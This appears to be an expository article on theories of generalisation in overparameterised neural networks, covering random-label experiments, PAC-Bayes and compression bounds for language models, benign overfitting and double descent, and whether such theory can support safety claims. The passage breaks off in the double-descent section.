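# Theories of generalisation and optimisation in overparameterised networks as a basis for predictive laws and safety claims

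## Overparameterised networks and what would count as a law of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. An overparameterised network has enough parameters to fit its training examples exactly in many different ways. Such networks often predict well on new data, which classical statistics gave little reason to expect, since a function flexible enough to fit anything can fit chance features of its examples as easily as the underlying pattern. Explaining why they predict well has occupied much of machine-learning theory for the past decade, and some researchers now think the explanation will take the form of quantitative laws of training, comparable to the laws of motion in physics. Whether they are right also matters for AI safety, because engineers who could predict what training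 produces would not have to rely on trial and error alone.

### The vocabulary of training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a training run into four ingredients. The architecture is the form of the function f(x; θ), which turns an input x into an output by way of the parameters θ. The data are examples, each an input with its correct output, from some source that nobody can write down in full. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The update rule changes the parameters so as to reduce the loss, in the simplest case by gradient descent:

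θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss L fastest, so each step moves the parameters in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η controls how far. Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Learning rate, batch size and width (the number of units in a layer) are hyperparameters, meaning settings chosen before training starts.

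Training loss is the average loss on the examples used for fitting. Test loss is the average loss on fresh examples from the same source, and the generalisation gap is test loss minus training loss. That the examples come from the same source is a large assumption. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the standard theory treats old and new examples alike as independent draws from one unknown distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a model receives in training or testing and those it receives in use. For example, it occurs when a network trained on data from one hospital's scanner is used at another hospital.

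### One data point and two weights

The smallest overparameterised model has two weights and one training example. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the example be the input (2, 1) with correct output 5. Every pair of weights (w₁, w₂) on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fits the example exactly, so infinitely many pairs have zero training loss, including (2, 1), (0, 5) and (3, −1). But on a new input such as (1, 3), these three pairs predict 5, 15 and 0.

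Gradient descent nonetheless converges to a definite answer. With the loss ½(2w₁ + w₂ − 5)², the gradient is the current error times the input (2, 1), so every step moves the weights along the direction (2, 1). Weights that start at (0, 0) therefore stay on the line through the origin in that direction, which crosses the line of exact fits only at (2, 1). At a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to (1, 0.5), then (1.5, 0.75), and the error halves at each step. The end point is also the exact fit with the smallest norm (the length √(w₁² + w₂²) of the weight vector), because the path from the origin meets the line of exact fits at a right angle and is therefore the shortest path to it.

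The loss contains no term that rewards a small norm. The outcome depends on both the update rule and the starting point, and a start at (1, −2) would lead to (3, −1) instead. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training procedure more likely to reach some of the functions that fit the data than others.

It also depends on how one describes the inputs. Suppose someone records the second feature in units ten times smaller, so that the training input becomes (2, 10) and the new input (1, 30). Gradient descent from zero then predicts about 14.5 for the new input instead of 5, although the facts are the same. Sterkenburg and his co-authors argue more generally that the simplicity of a single function is relative to an encoding, and they know of no theorem that connects such simplicity to good prediction.

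Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave the same argument for n examples and at least n weights. Each update adds a multiple of some data point, so the final weights are a weighted sum of the data points, and only one such sum fits every label (provided no data point is a weighted sum of the others). They also found that the norm is a poor predictor of test loss. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, such an exact fit had a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform cut the error to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390.

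### Why classical theory expected overfitting

Statistical learning theory starts from the model class, the set of all functions that the learner might return. It looks for conditions under which, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every function h in the class satisfies

|training loss of h − test loss of h| ≤ ε.

Uniform convergence means that training loss is close to test loss for every function in the class at once. It is then close for whichever function the training procedure returns, so a low training loss is good evidence of a low test loss. The field's central theorem is that a class has this property exactly when its capacity is finite, and the guarantee gets tighter as capacity falls. For yes-or-no classification, the measure of capacity is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible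 way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for some sets of three points but for no set of four, so their VC dimension is three.

This led to the textbook advice to choose a model class of intermediate size or add an explicit regulariser, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. A class that is too small underfits, missing real patterns, and one that is too large overfits, matching noise in the examples, so test loss should fall and then rise as models grow.

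The advice goes further than the theorem. Parameter count is an unreliable guide to capacity, as Sterkenburg and colleagues illustrate with the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter but infinite VC dimension. The theorem also gives a guarantee for small classes, but does not imply that a large class must fail on the particular data at hand. The classical approach does fail in one case, when a network fits noisy labels exactly. If even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of new cases, a network with zero training error has a generalisation gap of at least q, however much data it is trained on.

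### The random-label experiment

Training might still reach only a small class of networks, even if the architecture allows a large one. Zhang et al. tested this by training standard networks on data with no pattern linking images to labels. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten categories, with a random one and kept the hyperparameters they had used for the true labels. The table gives the networks' accuracies without weight decay or random cropping. All four networks fitted the true training labels perfectly.

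| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

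Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Because the labels were random, the networks could learn nothing that carried over to new images, yet they fitted the training labels almost perfectly in only a small multiple of the usual training time. As the share of corrupted labels grew, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily towards 90%. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% test accuracy.

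The paper backs this up with a theorem that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. For the paper's cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, and the small Inception network had sixteen times as many.

The same network, trained with the same update rule and hyperparameters, had a gap of about 14 percentage points between training and test accuracy on true labels and about 90 on random ones. Only the labels changed, so no quantity that ignores them can explain the difference. This rules out VC dimension and several related measures. Adding explicit regularisers does not fix the classical account either. Cropping and weight decay together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain that explains little of its success. On ImageNet the regularisers raised accuracy by 18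 points, from 59.80% to 77.84%, so the paper's description of them as something like a tuning aid seems too dismissive there, although 59.80% is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

None of this contradicts the classical theorems, whose conditions the networks fail to meet, or rules out bounds that take the data into account. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) conjectured in *Deep learning* that overparameterisation makes exact fits easy for gradient methods to find, that these methods regularise implicitly, and that the resulting fits can be harmless. Their proofs concern simpler models than the networks in use. Wilson goes further in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), arguing that generalisation never needed rethinking, since plain linear models reproduce the same surprises. The two-weight model gives his argument some support because it is not a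 deep network.

The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, but they train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the parameters no longer outnumber the data. The puzzle of the exact fit therefore does not arise for them in its original form, but the puzzle of inductive bias remains.

### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors argued that a scientific theory of deep learning is already emerging. They propose to call it learning mechanics, a theory of training dynamics that predicts coarse averages, much as the gas laws describe pressure without following each molecule. Their evidence includes simplified models, such as networks with all nonlinear steps removed, whose training dynamics can be solved exactly. Letting a network's width or depth go to infinity also simplifies the mathematics, and it separates training in which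 the network's internal features barely change from training in which they adapt to the data. Some measured quantities, including test loss, follow simple empirical formulas. Theorists have also learned to separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest, so that a learning rate tuned on a small model can also work for a large one.

The fifth body of work concerns universality, meaning behaviour that recurs across very different systems. Two kinds of image generator with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of language and vision models grow more alike as the models improve. Imbue's *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a launch post from the company that funded the retreat where the paper began, calls universality the strongest possible signal that a compact explanation exists.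 That claim is too strong, since the paper itself cites recent work in which the apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

The authors are optimistic largely because training is easy to measure. An astronomer has to infer the equations of motion from observation, whereas an engineer who trains a network wrote the update rule, can record every weight, gradient and loss value, and can repeat the run with one setting changed. The authors attribute the difficulty to complexity, since the ingredients interact nonlinearly across a huge number of dimensions and no one has yet found a simple description of natural data. They also caution that most aggregate quantities do not obey any simple law, so researchers have to find the few that do.

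They also prefer accurate predictions of the average case to rigorous bounds on the worst case. The two-weight model illustrates the difference. Every rule consistent with the single example has weights (2 + t, 1 − 2t) for some number t, and gradient descent from zero always finds the rule with t = 0. Its error on the new input (1, 3) is therefore 5|t|, which has no upper bound if t can be any number. If instead t varies from problem to problem with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, the root-mean-square error is exactly 1. This prediction is precise and testable, but it does not rule out an occasional problem in which t is 3 and the error is 15.

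The authors want the theory for safety as well as for scientific curiosity and better engineering. They argue that some regulation of AI will probably be necessary and that it is hard to regulate a technology we cannot clearly describe. They also hope to put firmer foundations under mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. These are goals for a mature theory. Some critics, including the Alignment Forum's *Quick paper review*, doubt that the present work is as useful as the authors believe. Critics also doubt that coarse averages are the right level at which to study behaviour.

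### Predictive laws and safety claims

Simon and colleagues want simple, repeatable measurements to support their theory's claims, and they want it to be clear where the theory breaks down. We can turn these aims into four tests for a predictive law. The law must relate measurable quantities, and its prediction must come before the training run. Its proponents must report its accuracy on runs that were not used to find the formula, and they must state the range over which it holds.

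The two-weight model supplies a law that passes. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − η(x₁² + x₂²), which for the input (2, 1) is 1 − 5η. Anyone can compute this factor before training and check it against any run of the model, where it holds exactly. The error shrinks towards zero for learning rates between 0 and 0.4, but at 0.5 the factor is −1.5 and the error grows without limit. The proposal that a smaller norm means a smaller test loss also involves measurable quantities, but its prediction was wrong on MNIST. The random-label experiment established a fact that any theory must accommodate, but it came with no formula for the size of the gap.

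A safety claim states that a specified harmful behaviour occurs in use with at most a stated probability, and gives grounds for that statement. An example is the claim, with supporting grounds, that an assistant serving a bank's customers will disclose one customer's data to another in at most one conversation in a million. Even a very accurate law for test loss falls short of supporting such a claim. Test loss averages over everything the network does, so a rare but severe error barely changes it. It also refers to examples from the same source as the training data, while the safety claim is about use.

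Several kinds of research might close the gap. Theorems establish a conclusion, such as an upper bound on test loss, under stated assumptions. Exactly solved models replace the network with a system whose behaviour is simple enough to describe with a formula. Infinite-size limits describe what networks approach as their width or depth grows. Laboratory measurements can reveal regularities in real training runs under controlled conditions. Extrapolation extends a curve fitted to small runs to predict the result of a much larger one. Behavioural experiments test what a trained network does with new inputs, especially when the training data fits more than one answer.

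## Theorems that bound test error

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a model's test loss that holds with a stated probability and can be computed from the model and its training data. A bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the loss from guessing. Bounds based on VC dimension are vacuous for large networks because they depend on every function the architecture could express, including those that fit random labels. Newer bounds depend on the function that training returns and are tighter when that function has a short description.

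### From one function to a finite class

Take one function h, chosen before anyone looks at the data, and a loss between 0 and 1. In classification, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate. The training loss of h is then an average of n independent numbers whose expected value is the test loss. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, gives

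P(test loss − training loss > ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

With 10,000 examples, for instance, the gap exceeds 0.012 with a probability of about 5% at most.

Training violates the condition, because it selects h for doing well on these very examples. The remedy is a guarantee that covers every function in the class H at once. The probability that at least one of them has a gap above ε is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, |H| exp(−2nε²). Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

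test loss ≤ training loss + √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

A network stored on a computer belongs to a finite class, though a huge one. A billion 16-bit parameters have 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. With a billion independent examples, and ignoring the ln(1/δ) term, the bound on the gap between training and test loss is about 2.35. The loss cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no information.

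### Description length

The derivation gave every function the same share of the failure probability δ, but the shares can differ. If function h gets the share P(h)δ, where the weights P(h) sum to at most 1 and do not depend on the data, the same steps give a bound with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln|H|. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) credits this bound to David McAllester's work in the late 1990s and notes that equal weights recover the finite-class bound.

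A binary code is a convenient source of weights. Suppose each function has a codeword of L(h) bits, and no codeword is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−L(h)) then sum to at most 1, so they can serve as P(h), and the bound becomes

test loss ≤ training loss + √[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

With a billion examples, a description of one million bits gives a term of about 0.019. The term reaches 1 at 2.9 billion bits, or 2.9 bits per parameter for a network with a billion parameters. It falls to 0.1 only if the description fits into 29 million bits, about 0.03 bits per parameter. In practice, researchers compress the trained network, measure the file size C in bits, and replace L(h) ln 2 with C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where the extra 2 ln C accounts for encoding the file's length.

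The code has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise one could give the trained network a one-bit codeword and claim a tight bound that the theorem does not justify. Sterkenburg and his co-authors objected that simplicity is relative to an encoding. The bound partly addresses this objection because it holds for any code fixed in advance, but it is tight only if the code gives short codewords to the functions that training finds.

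The bound also gives no guarantee for a network that fits random labels exactly, as it should. Anyone who has the training images can recover the labels by running the network, so its description must contain about as much information as the labels. For n random labels in ten categories, that is n log₂ 10 bits, which makes the square root at least about 1.07 for any n, above the maximum possible error of 1. A network that fits true labels may have a much shorter description.

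### PAC-Bayes bounds

A codeword specifies one exact setting of the weights, even when many nearby settings would do equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid this needless precision by certifying a distribution over networks. One fixes a prior distribution P before seeing the data, then after training chooses a second distribution Q, the posterior, which may depend on the data in any way. The certified predictor draws new weights from Q for each prediction.

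The cost of moving from P to Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) when h comes from Q. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the standard theorem. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average test loss under Q ≤ average training loss under Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n].

The proof takes four steps.

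1. Let g(h) be the gap between the test loss and the training loss of a fixed h. A sharpened form of Hoeffding's inequality shows that exp(2n g(h)²) has an expected value of at most 2√n over the draw of the training set.
2. Because P does not depend on the data, the same limit applies after averaging over h drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, this average is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
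3. For any Q, the average of 2n g(h)² under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(2n g(h)²) under P. This step brings in the posterior, and it holds for all posteriors at once.
4. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives the theorem.

A single weight illustrates how tolerating imprecision reduces the divergence. Suppose its prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training moves it to 1. If the network works only when the weight is accurate to about 0.1, a posterior with that standard deviation has a divergence of 2.31 nats from the prior (a nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits). If the network tolerates a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence falls to 0.82 nats. Even 0.82 nats per weight is too much for a million weights and 50,000 examples, where the average must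 be below 0.1 for the square root to stay below 1. When Q puts all its probability on one function h from a countable class, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as in the description-length bound.

### The case against uniform convergence

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds*, computed a numerical PAC-Bayes bound by training a distribution over weights to make the bound small. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the bound was informative for true labels but vacuous for noisy ones. Later work produced informative bounds on harder image datasets. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites a 2022 bound that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%, compared with 90% error from guessing.

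Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that bounds based on uniform convergence could never succeed. They constructed examples in which these bounds fail even when the function class is shrunk to only the functions that gradient descent returns, all of which have low test error.

A simplified linear example shows how. Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to 0.0707 times the label (+1 or −1), and 10,000 noise coordinates that form a random vector of length about 1. Training sets the weights to the sum of 100 inputs, each multiplied by its label, as one gradient step from zero does for a linear loss. The classifier is right when the label times its output is positive. On a fresh input, the signal contributes 100 × 0.0707² = 0.5 to this product. The noise contributes only about ±0.1, because independent random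 vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. Test error is therefore close to zero.

Reversing the noise in every training example gives a data set exactly as likely as the original. But the weights contain each original noise vector, so the noise contributes −1 on the reversed examples. The product becomes about −0.5, and the classifier gets all 100 wrong. A uniform guarantee may exclude a fraction δ of data sets, but it cannot exclude the reversed versions of nearly all data sets, so the gap it allows must be close to 1.

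The argument is decisive against two-sided guarantees in such settings. It does not refute a bound that only caps test loss from above, because on the reversed data the training error is higher than the test error. The description-length bound is of this kind, but applying it usefully here requires changing the classifier. The learned weights include 10,000 random-looking numbers, which take many bits to write down, whereas the rule "use the sign of the first coordinate" is one of only 20,002 rules that use a single coordinate and a sign. This rule makes no training errors, and at δ = 0.05 the finite-class bound caps its test error at about 25%, but that bound does not cover the classifier that training produced.

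Even an informative bound on test error may rank networks in the wrong order. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang et al., 2019) compared many proposed measures on networks trained with different hyperparameters. Measures based on weight norms did poorly, and Bazinet and colleagues cite the comparison for cases in which such measures were negatively correlated with generalisation. In those cases, choosing networks by the measure would tend to select the worse ones.

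### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Consecutive tokens depend on each other, which violates the independence assumption. The loss also has no upper limit, because that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, dealt with dependence between tokens by treating each document as one example. To limit the loss, they mixed the model's predictions (weight 1 − α) with a uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary (weight α), so every token has a probability of at least α/V. With 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the loss varies over a range of 18.8 bits. This range multiplies the square root in the bound. A larger α narrows the range but worsens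 the predictions, so the researchers searched for the best compromise.

There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the model's description had to be very short. The researchers trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) by adjusting only a short vector of numbers, which a fixed random projection expanded into changes to the weights. A random seed reproduces the starting weights and the projection, so only the short vector has to be encoded. The resulting bound on the loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing. The compressed model's measured loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. An ordinarily trained model had a loss of 4.35, but its bound of 70.76 was vacuous.

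*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, a second paper by Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), treats tokens rather than documents as the data points. At each position it compares the actual loss with its expected value given the preceding text. The difference averages zero whatever came before, so the running total of these differences is a martingale, a sequence with no predictable drift. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's result to such totals, and n becomes the number of tokens. However, the bound applies to an average in which only the next token is redrawn and the contexts of the evaluated text stay fixed, so it does not cover new contexts.

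With 9 billion tokens of web text, or the 1.2 trillion they used for Meta's LLaMA2 models, the bound allowed a much longer description of the model, so they could take publicly available models and simply round the weights after training (quantisation). The LLaMA2 versions in the table use 2 bits per weight.

| Certified model | Unit of data | Cap, bits per token | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 architecture, 124 million parameters, trained in compressed form | document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
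| GPT-2 architecture, 849 million, trained in compressed form | document | 12.01 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million, quantised | token | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million, quantised | token | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion, quantised | token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion, quantised | token | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion, quantised | token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The token-level caps guarantee better prediction by GPT-2 than by a model based on simple word statistics. GPT-2's cap was 7.61 bits, while the best cap for a Markov chain, which uses stored frequencies to predict each token from the few before it, was 10.5 bits.

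The evidence on model size is less encouraging. The 2023 paper presents its bounds as proof that larger models generalise better, but they range only from 11.95 to 12.12 bits, and the bounds on the rate of wrong next-token guesses show no clear trend. In the 2024 results, the bounds loosen with size because the compressed model file grows while the data set does not. At exactly 2 bits per weight, the square-root term in the bound is about 0.06 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 and 0.20 for the 70-billion one. The researchers found that the average loss they bound, which they estimated by sampling, tracks GPT-2's accuracy on other tasks with a correlation of 97.9%, but the bounds rank the GPT-2 models in the reverse order.

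Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, let the data grow with the model, at about 20 training tokens per parameter. Their complexity term is approximately

C = (parameters / tokens) × (bits per parameter) × ln 2.

They also kept the token-by-token approach but replaced Azuma's inequality with one that accounts for how much the loss varies. This reduces the leading term from ln V × √(C/2) to ln V × C. In their worked example, with 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, C is about 1/9 and ln V is about 11, so the term drops from 2.6 to 1.2 nats. Mixing in random guesses adds about 0.5 nats, and loss variation and quantisation add a little more, so the total gap between training and test loss is at most 1.8 nats. With a training loss of around 2 nats, the bound on test loss is about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for random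 guessing.

They evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, a family trained on public data, but excluded the 12-billion-parameter version because it did not quantise properly. The bound improved with model size only because the small contributions from loss variation and quantisation shrank. The two largest terms stayed constant at 4 bits per parameter.

A different measure is used to show that complexity itself falls. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each piece of data using the model's current predictions and transmits it, then both sides train on it, so their models remain identical. When all the data has arrived, the receiver also has the trained model. The extra bits sent, beyond what the final model would have needed to encode the data, equal the area between the loss curve and its final value. This area is an approximate upper limit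 on the information in the model. For Pythia, the limit grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. It is looser than counting bits at Pythia's sizes, and the fitted curves cross somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters, beyond the sizes tested.

### Improvements in 2026

Compression changes the model, so the guarantee may not apply to the network that people use. Bazinet and colleagues address this with a surrogate, a simpler model that has a tight bound of its own. Whenever the original network misclassifies an input, either the surrogate does too or the two disagree. The original's error rate is therefore at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. If bounds cap the surrogate's error at 8% and the disagreement at 3%, the original errs on at most 11% of inputs. The probability that this combined bound fails is at most the sum of the two bounds'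 failure probabilities. Measuring disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels. The researchers applied the method to image classifiers and to two language models that classify product reviews, without altering any of the networks. The method works only if someone can find a simple surrogate that closely imitates the original network.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the number of active features in a dictionary of its internal features, instead of the number of weights. The resulting upper bound on test error is 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 small, compared with 15.62 for guessing, and 13.60 for Google's Gemma-2B, compared with 17.97 for guessing. The GPT-2 result is fragile, because shrinking the calibration sample from 200,000 to 32,000 raises the bound to 20.11, which is worse than guessing and therefore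 vacuous.

The tightest of the new results concern fine-tuning. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks where a program can check the answer: mathematics, programming, general-knowledge questions and database queries. Since the base model is fixed, the description needs to cover only the change to its weights. They first trained a large update without restrictions, then trained a second model with very few trainable parameters to imitate the first, and rounded each of those parameters to one of five values. The theorem still applies because the bound depends on the description of the final update, not on the search that found it.

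A language model also samples its answers at random. The researchers treated the random numbers used in sampling as part of the input, so each answer is a fixed function of the prompt, those numbers and the update. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's. In the three domains with roughly 450,000 to 500,000 prompts, the complexity penalty was 7 to 8 points. By the description-length formula, this implies an update of roughly a kilobyte.

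The guarantee requires the base model to be independent of the training prompts, because the model acts as part of the code. Many of the prompts come from public collections, and if Qwen's developers included them in pretraining, the guarantee would no longer be justified.

### What a bound certifies

A bound applies to one specified model. The bounds for GPT-2 and LLaMA2 apply to the compressed or quantised network with some random guessing mixed in, and PAC-Bayes bounds usually apply to a network with freshly sampled weights. Extending a bound to the version used in a product requires a further argument, such as the disagreement bound.

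A bound also applies only to the loss it was computed for. A bound on average next-token loss does not limit how often a model makes false or harmful statements. The theorems allow any bounded loss, so a bank could assign a loss of 1 to each conversation in which its assistant discloses another customer's data, but a low bound would require a very large amount of data. If the model makes no errors on the training examples, a sharper version of the finite-class argument bounds the error rate by (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. For a description of a million bits, a bound of one in a million would require about 700 billion independent conversations, all checked and found to contain no disclosures.

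The guarantee holds for only one distribution. Document-level bounds cover new documents from the same source, and token-level bounds cover new continuations of contexts already in the data. Neither covers distribution shift, and Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail under it unless labelled data from the new domain is available. The probability 1 − δ is over draws of the training set, so a 95% guarantee means that the procedure gives a false upper bound for at most 5% of training sets. It does not describe how errors are spread across users or topics.

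### Wilson's argument and the reply

Wilson argues that bounds of this kind already explain the supposedly mysterious behaviour of deep learning. In his view, a learner can generalise just as well with a large class of functions as with a small one if it has a soft inductive bias, meaning that it prefers some functions without ruling out the others. He thinks it was a mistake to assume that the class had to be small.

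His main illustration is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The penalty multiplies the squared coefficient of xʲ by γʲ, with γ greater than 1. The polynomial can fit complicated data, but it uses its high-order terms only when they are needed to fit the data. On three regression problems, a fifteenth-order polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a second-order one and an unpenalised fifteenth-order one, at every data set size. The theoretical support comes from the description-length bound, which implies that a short program that fits the data well has a low test loss with high probability, even if the class contains every possible computer program.

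This is a good answer to the claim that overparameterisation contradicts learning theory, but it is an incomplete explanation of deep learning because it assumes that the trained network has a short description. In the polynomial example, a person wrote the penalty. Ordinary network training includes no explicit penalty to encourage compressibility, yet LLaMA2 models can be rounded to 2 bits per weight and still give informative caps. The bound uses the file size measured after training and does not predict it.

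Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. He suggests that, as networks grow, simple solutions occupy a larger share of the volume of weight settings that fit the data, so almost any search would find one. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low and obtained test results competitive with those of stochastic gradient descent. On this account, the preference for simple solutions would come from the architecture rather than the update rule, but it would remain unexplained why simple solutions occupy a larger share of the volume in larger networks. The account also cannot hold for every model, because with two weights and one example, the update rule and the starting point determined which exact fit training reached.

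Finzi and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own bound, writing that their information measure "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". Their bound comes closest to a prediction because its largest terms depend only on model size, data size and the number of bits per parameter, all of which an engineer can choose before training. But it allows a generalisation gap of 1.8 nats, while the gap observed in practice is very small compared with the training loss. That much slack is acceptable in a guarantee, but not in the average-case predictions that Simon and colleagues want.

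## Exactly solved linear and kernel models

Linear regression is simple enough that theorists can calculate its expected test error instead of only bounding it. The same calculation covers neural networks whose internal features barely change during training, because such networks behave like linear models.

### How a perfect fit to noise can be harmless

Linear regression predicts a weighted sum of features. With more features than examples, gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit whose weights have the smallest norm, as it did in the two-weight model. If the labels contain noise, this fit reproduces the noise on every training example. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when such a fit still predicts nearly as well as the best possible rule. They call this benign overfitting.

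The answer depends on the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the inputs' covariance matrix, which are the variances of the inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. Suppose we have 100 training examples whose inputs have variance 1 along 10 major directions and variance 0.01 along 1,000 minor directions. The labels depend only on the major directions, apart from noise of variance σ².

In the minor directions, each input has a squared length of about 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, and any two inputs are nearly perpendicular. Let r be the part of one example's label that the major directions do not explain. The minimum-norm fit adds roughly r/10 times the minor part of that example's input to the weights. This adds r/10 × 10 = r to the prediction on the same example. On a fresh input, it adds only about 0.03r, because the product of the two minor parts has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 0.32.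 All 100 contributions together have a variance of about 0.1σ². The fit therefore reproduces the noise at the training inputs and changes little elsewhere.

Estimating ten coefficients from 100 noisy examples costs about another 0.1σ². For a division after the k largest eigenvalues, the extra test error due to noise is roughly

σ² × (k/n + n/Rₖ), where Rₖ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², with both sums over i > k.

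Rₖ is an effective rank, a count of the minor directions that gives little weight to very small ones. In the example, R₁₀ is 1,000. The theorem places the division at the smallest k for which a second effective rank, rₖ = (Σλᵢ)/λₖ₊₁, also summed over i > k, exceeds a constant multiple of n. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) notes that the two ranks are related by rₖ ≤ Rₖ ≤ rₖ². The noise becomes harmless if k/n and n/Rₖ both shrink to zero as the data grows, so there must be far more minor directions than examples.

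The minor directions also absorb some of the signal. They act like a penalty of 10 on the weights in the major directions, so training recovers only about 100/(100 + 10), or 91%, of each true coefficient. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) covers both effects with a bound on the test error. When the effective ranks are large, the bound is approximately

(σ + ‖w*‖ √(T/n))²,

where w* is the vector of true weights and T is the total variance in the minor directions. Fitting the noise takes an extra norm of about σ√(n/T). A larger T makes the noise cheaper to fit but diverts more of the signal. The proof also bears on Nagarajan and Kolter's case against uniform convergence, because it uses a uniform guarantee that covers only the exact fits within a certain norm. Their counterexample relied on a classifier that gets the reversed data wrong, and such a classifier is not an exact fit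 to those data.

Many spectra do not meet the conditions. If λᵢ = 1/i², for instance, Rₖ is only about 3k, so k/n and n/Rₖ cannot both be small. The noise then raises the test error by a fixed proportion however much data there is, an effect called tempered overfitting. Bartlett and his co-authors found that benign overfitting occurs for a much narrower range of spectra in infinitely many dimensions than when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the sample size.

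Overfitting can be benign even when the model has learned nothing. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* proves that, when Rₖ is large enough, the exact fit performs almost as well as the best-tuned ridge regression, a version of linear regression that penalises large weights. This holds whether or not either can learn the target.

### Double descent

In many experiments, test error falls as models grow, rises as classical theory predicts, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. The error peaks when the number of parameters roughly equals the number of examples.

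Linear regression on n examples with p features of equal variance shows why. For large n and p, noise of variance σ² leads to a test error of σ² × n/(n − p) when p is below n, and σ² × p/(p − n) when p is above n. The table gives the factor multiplying σ² for n = 100.

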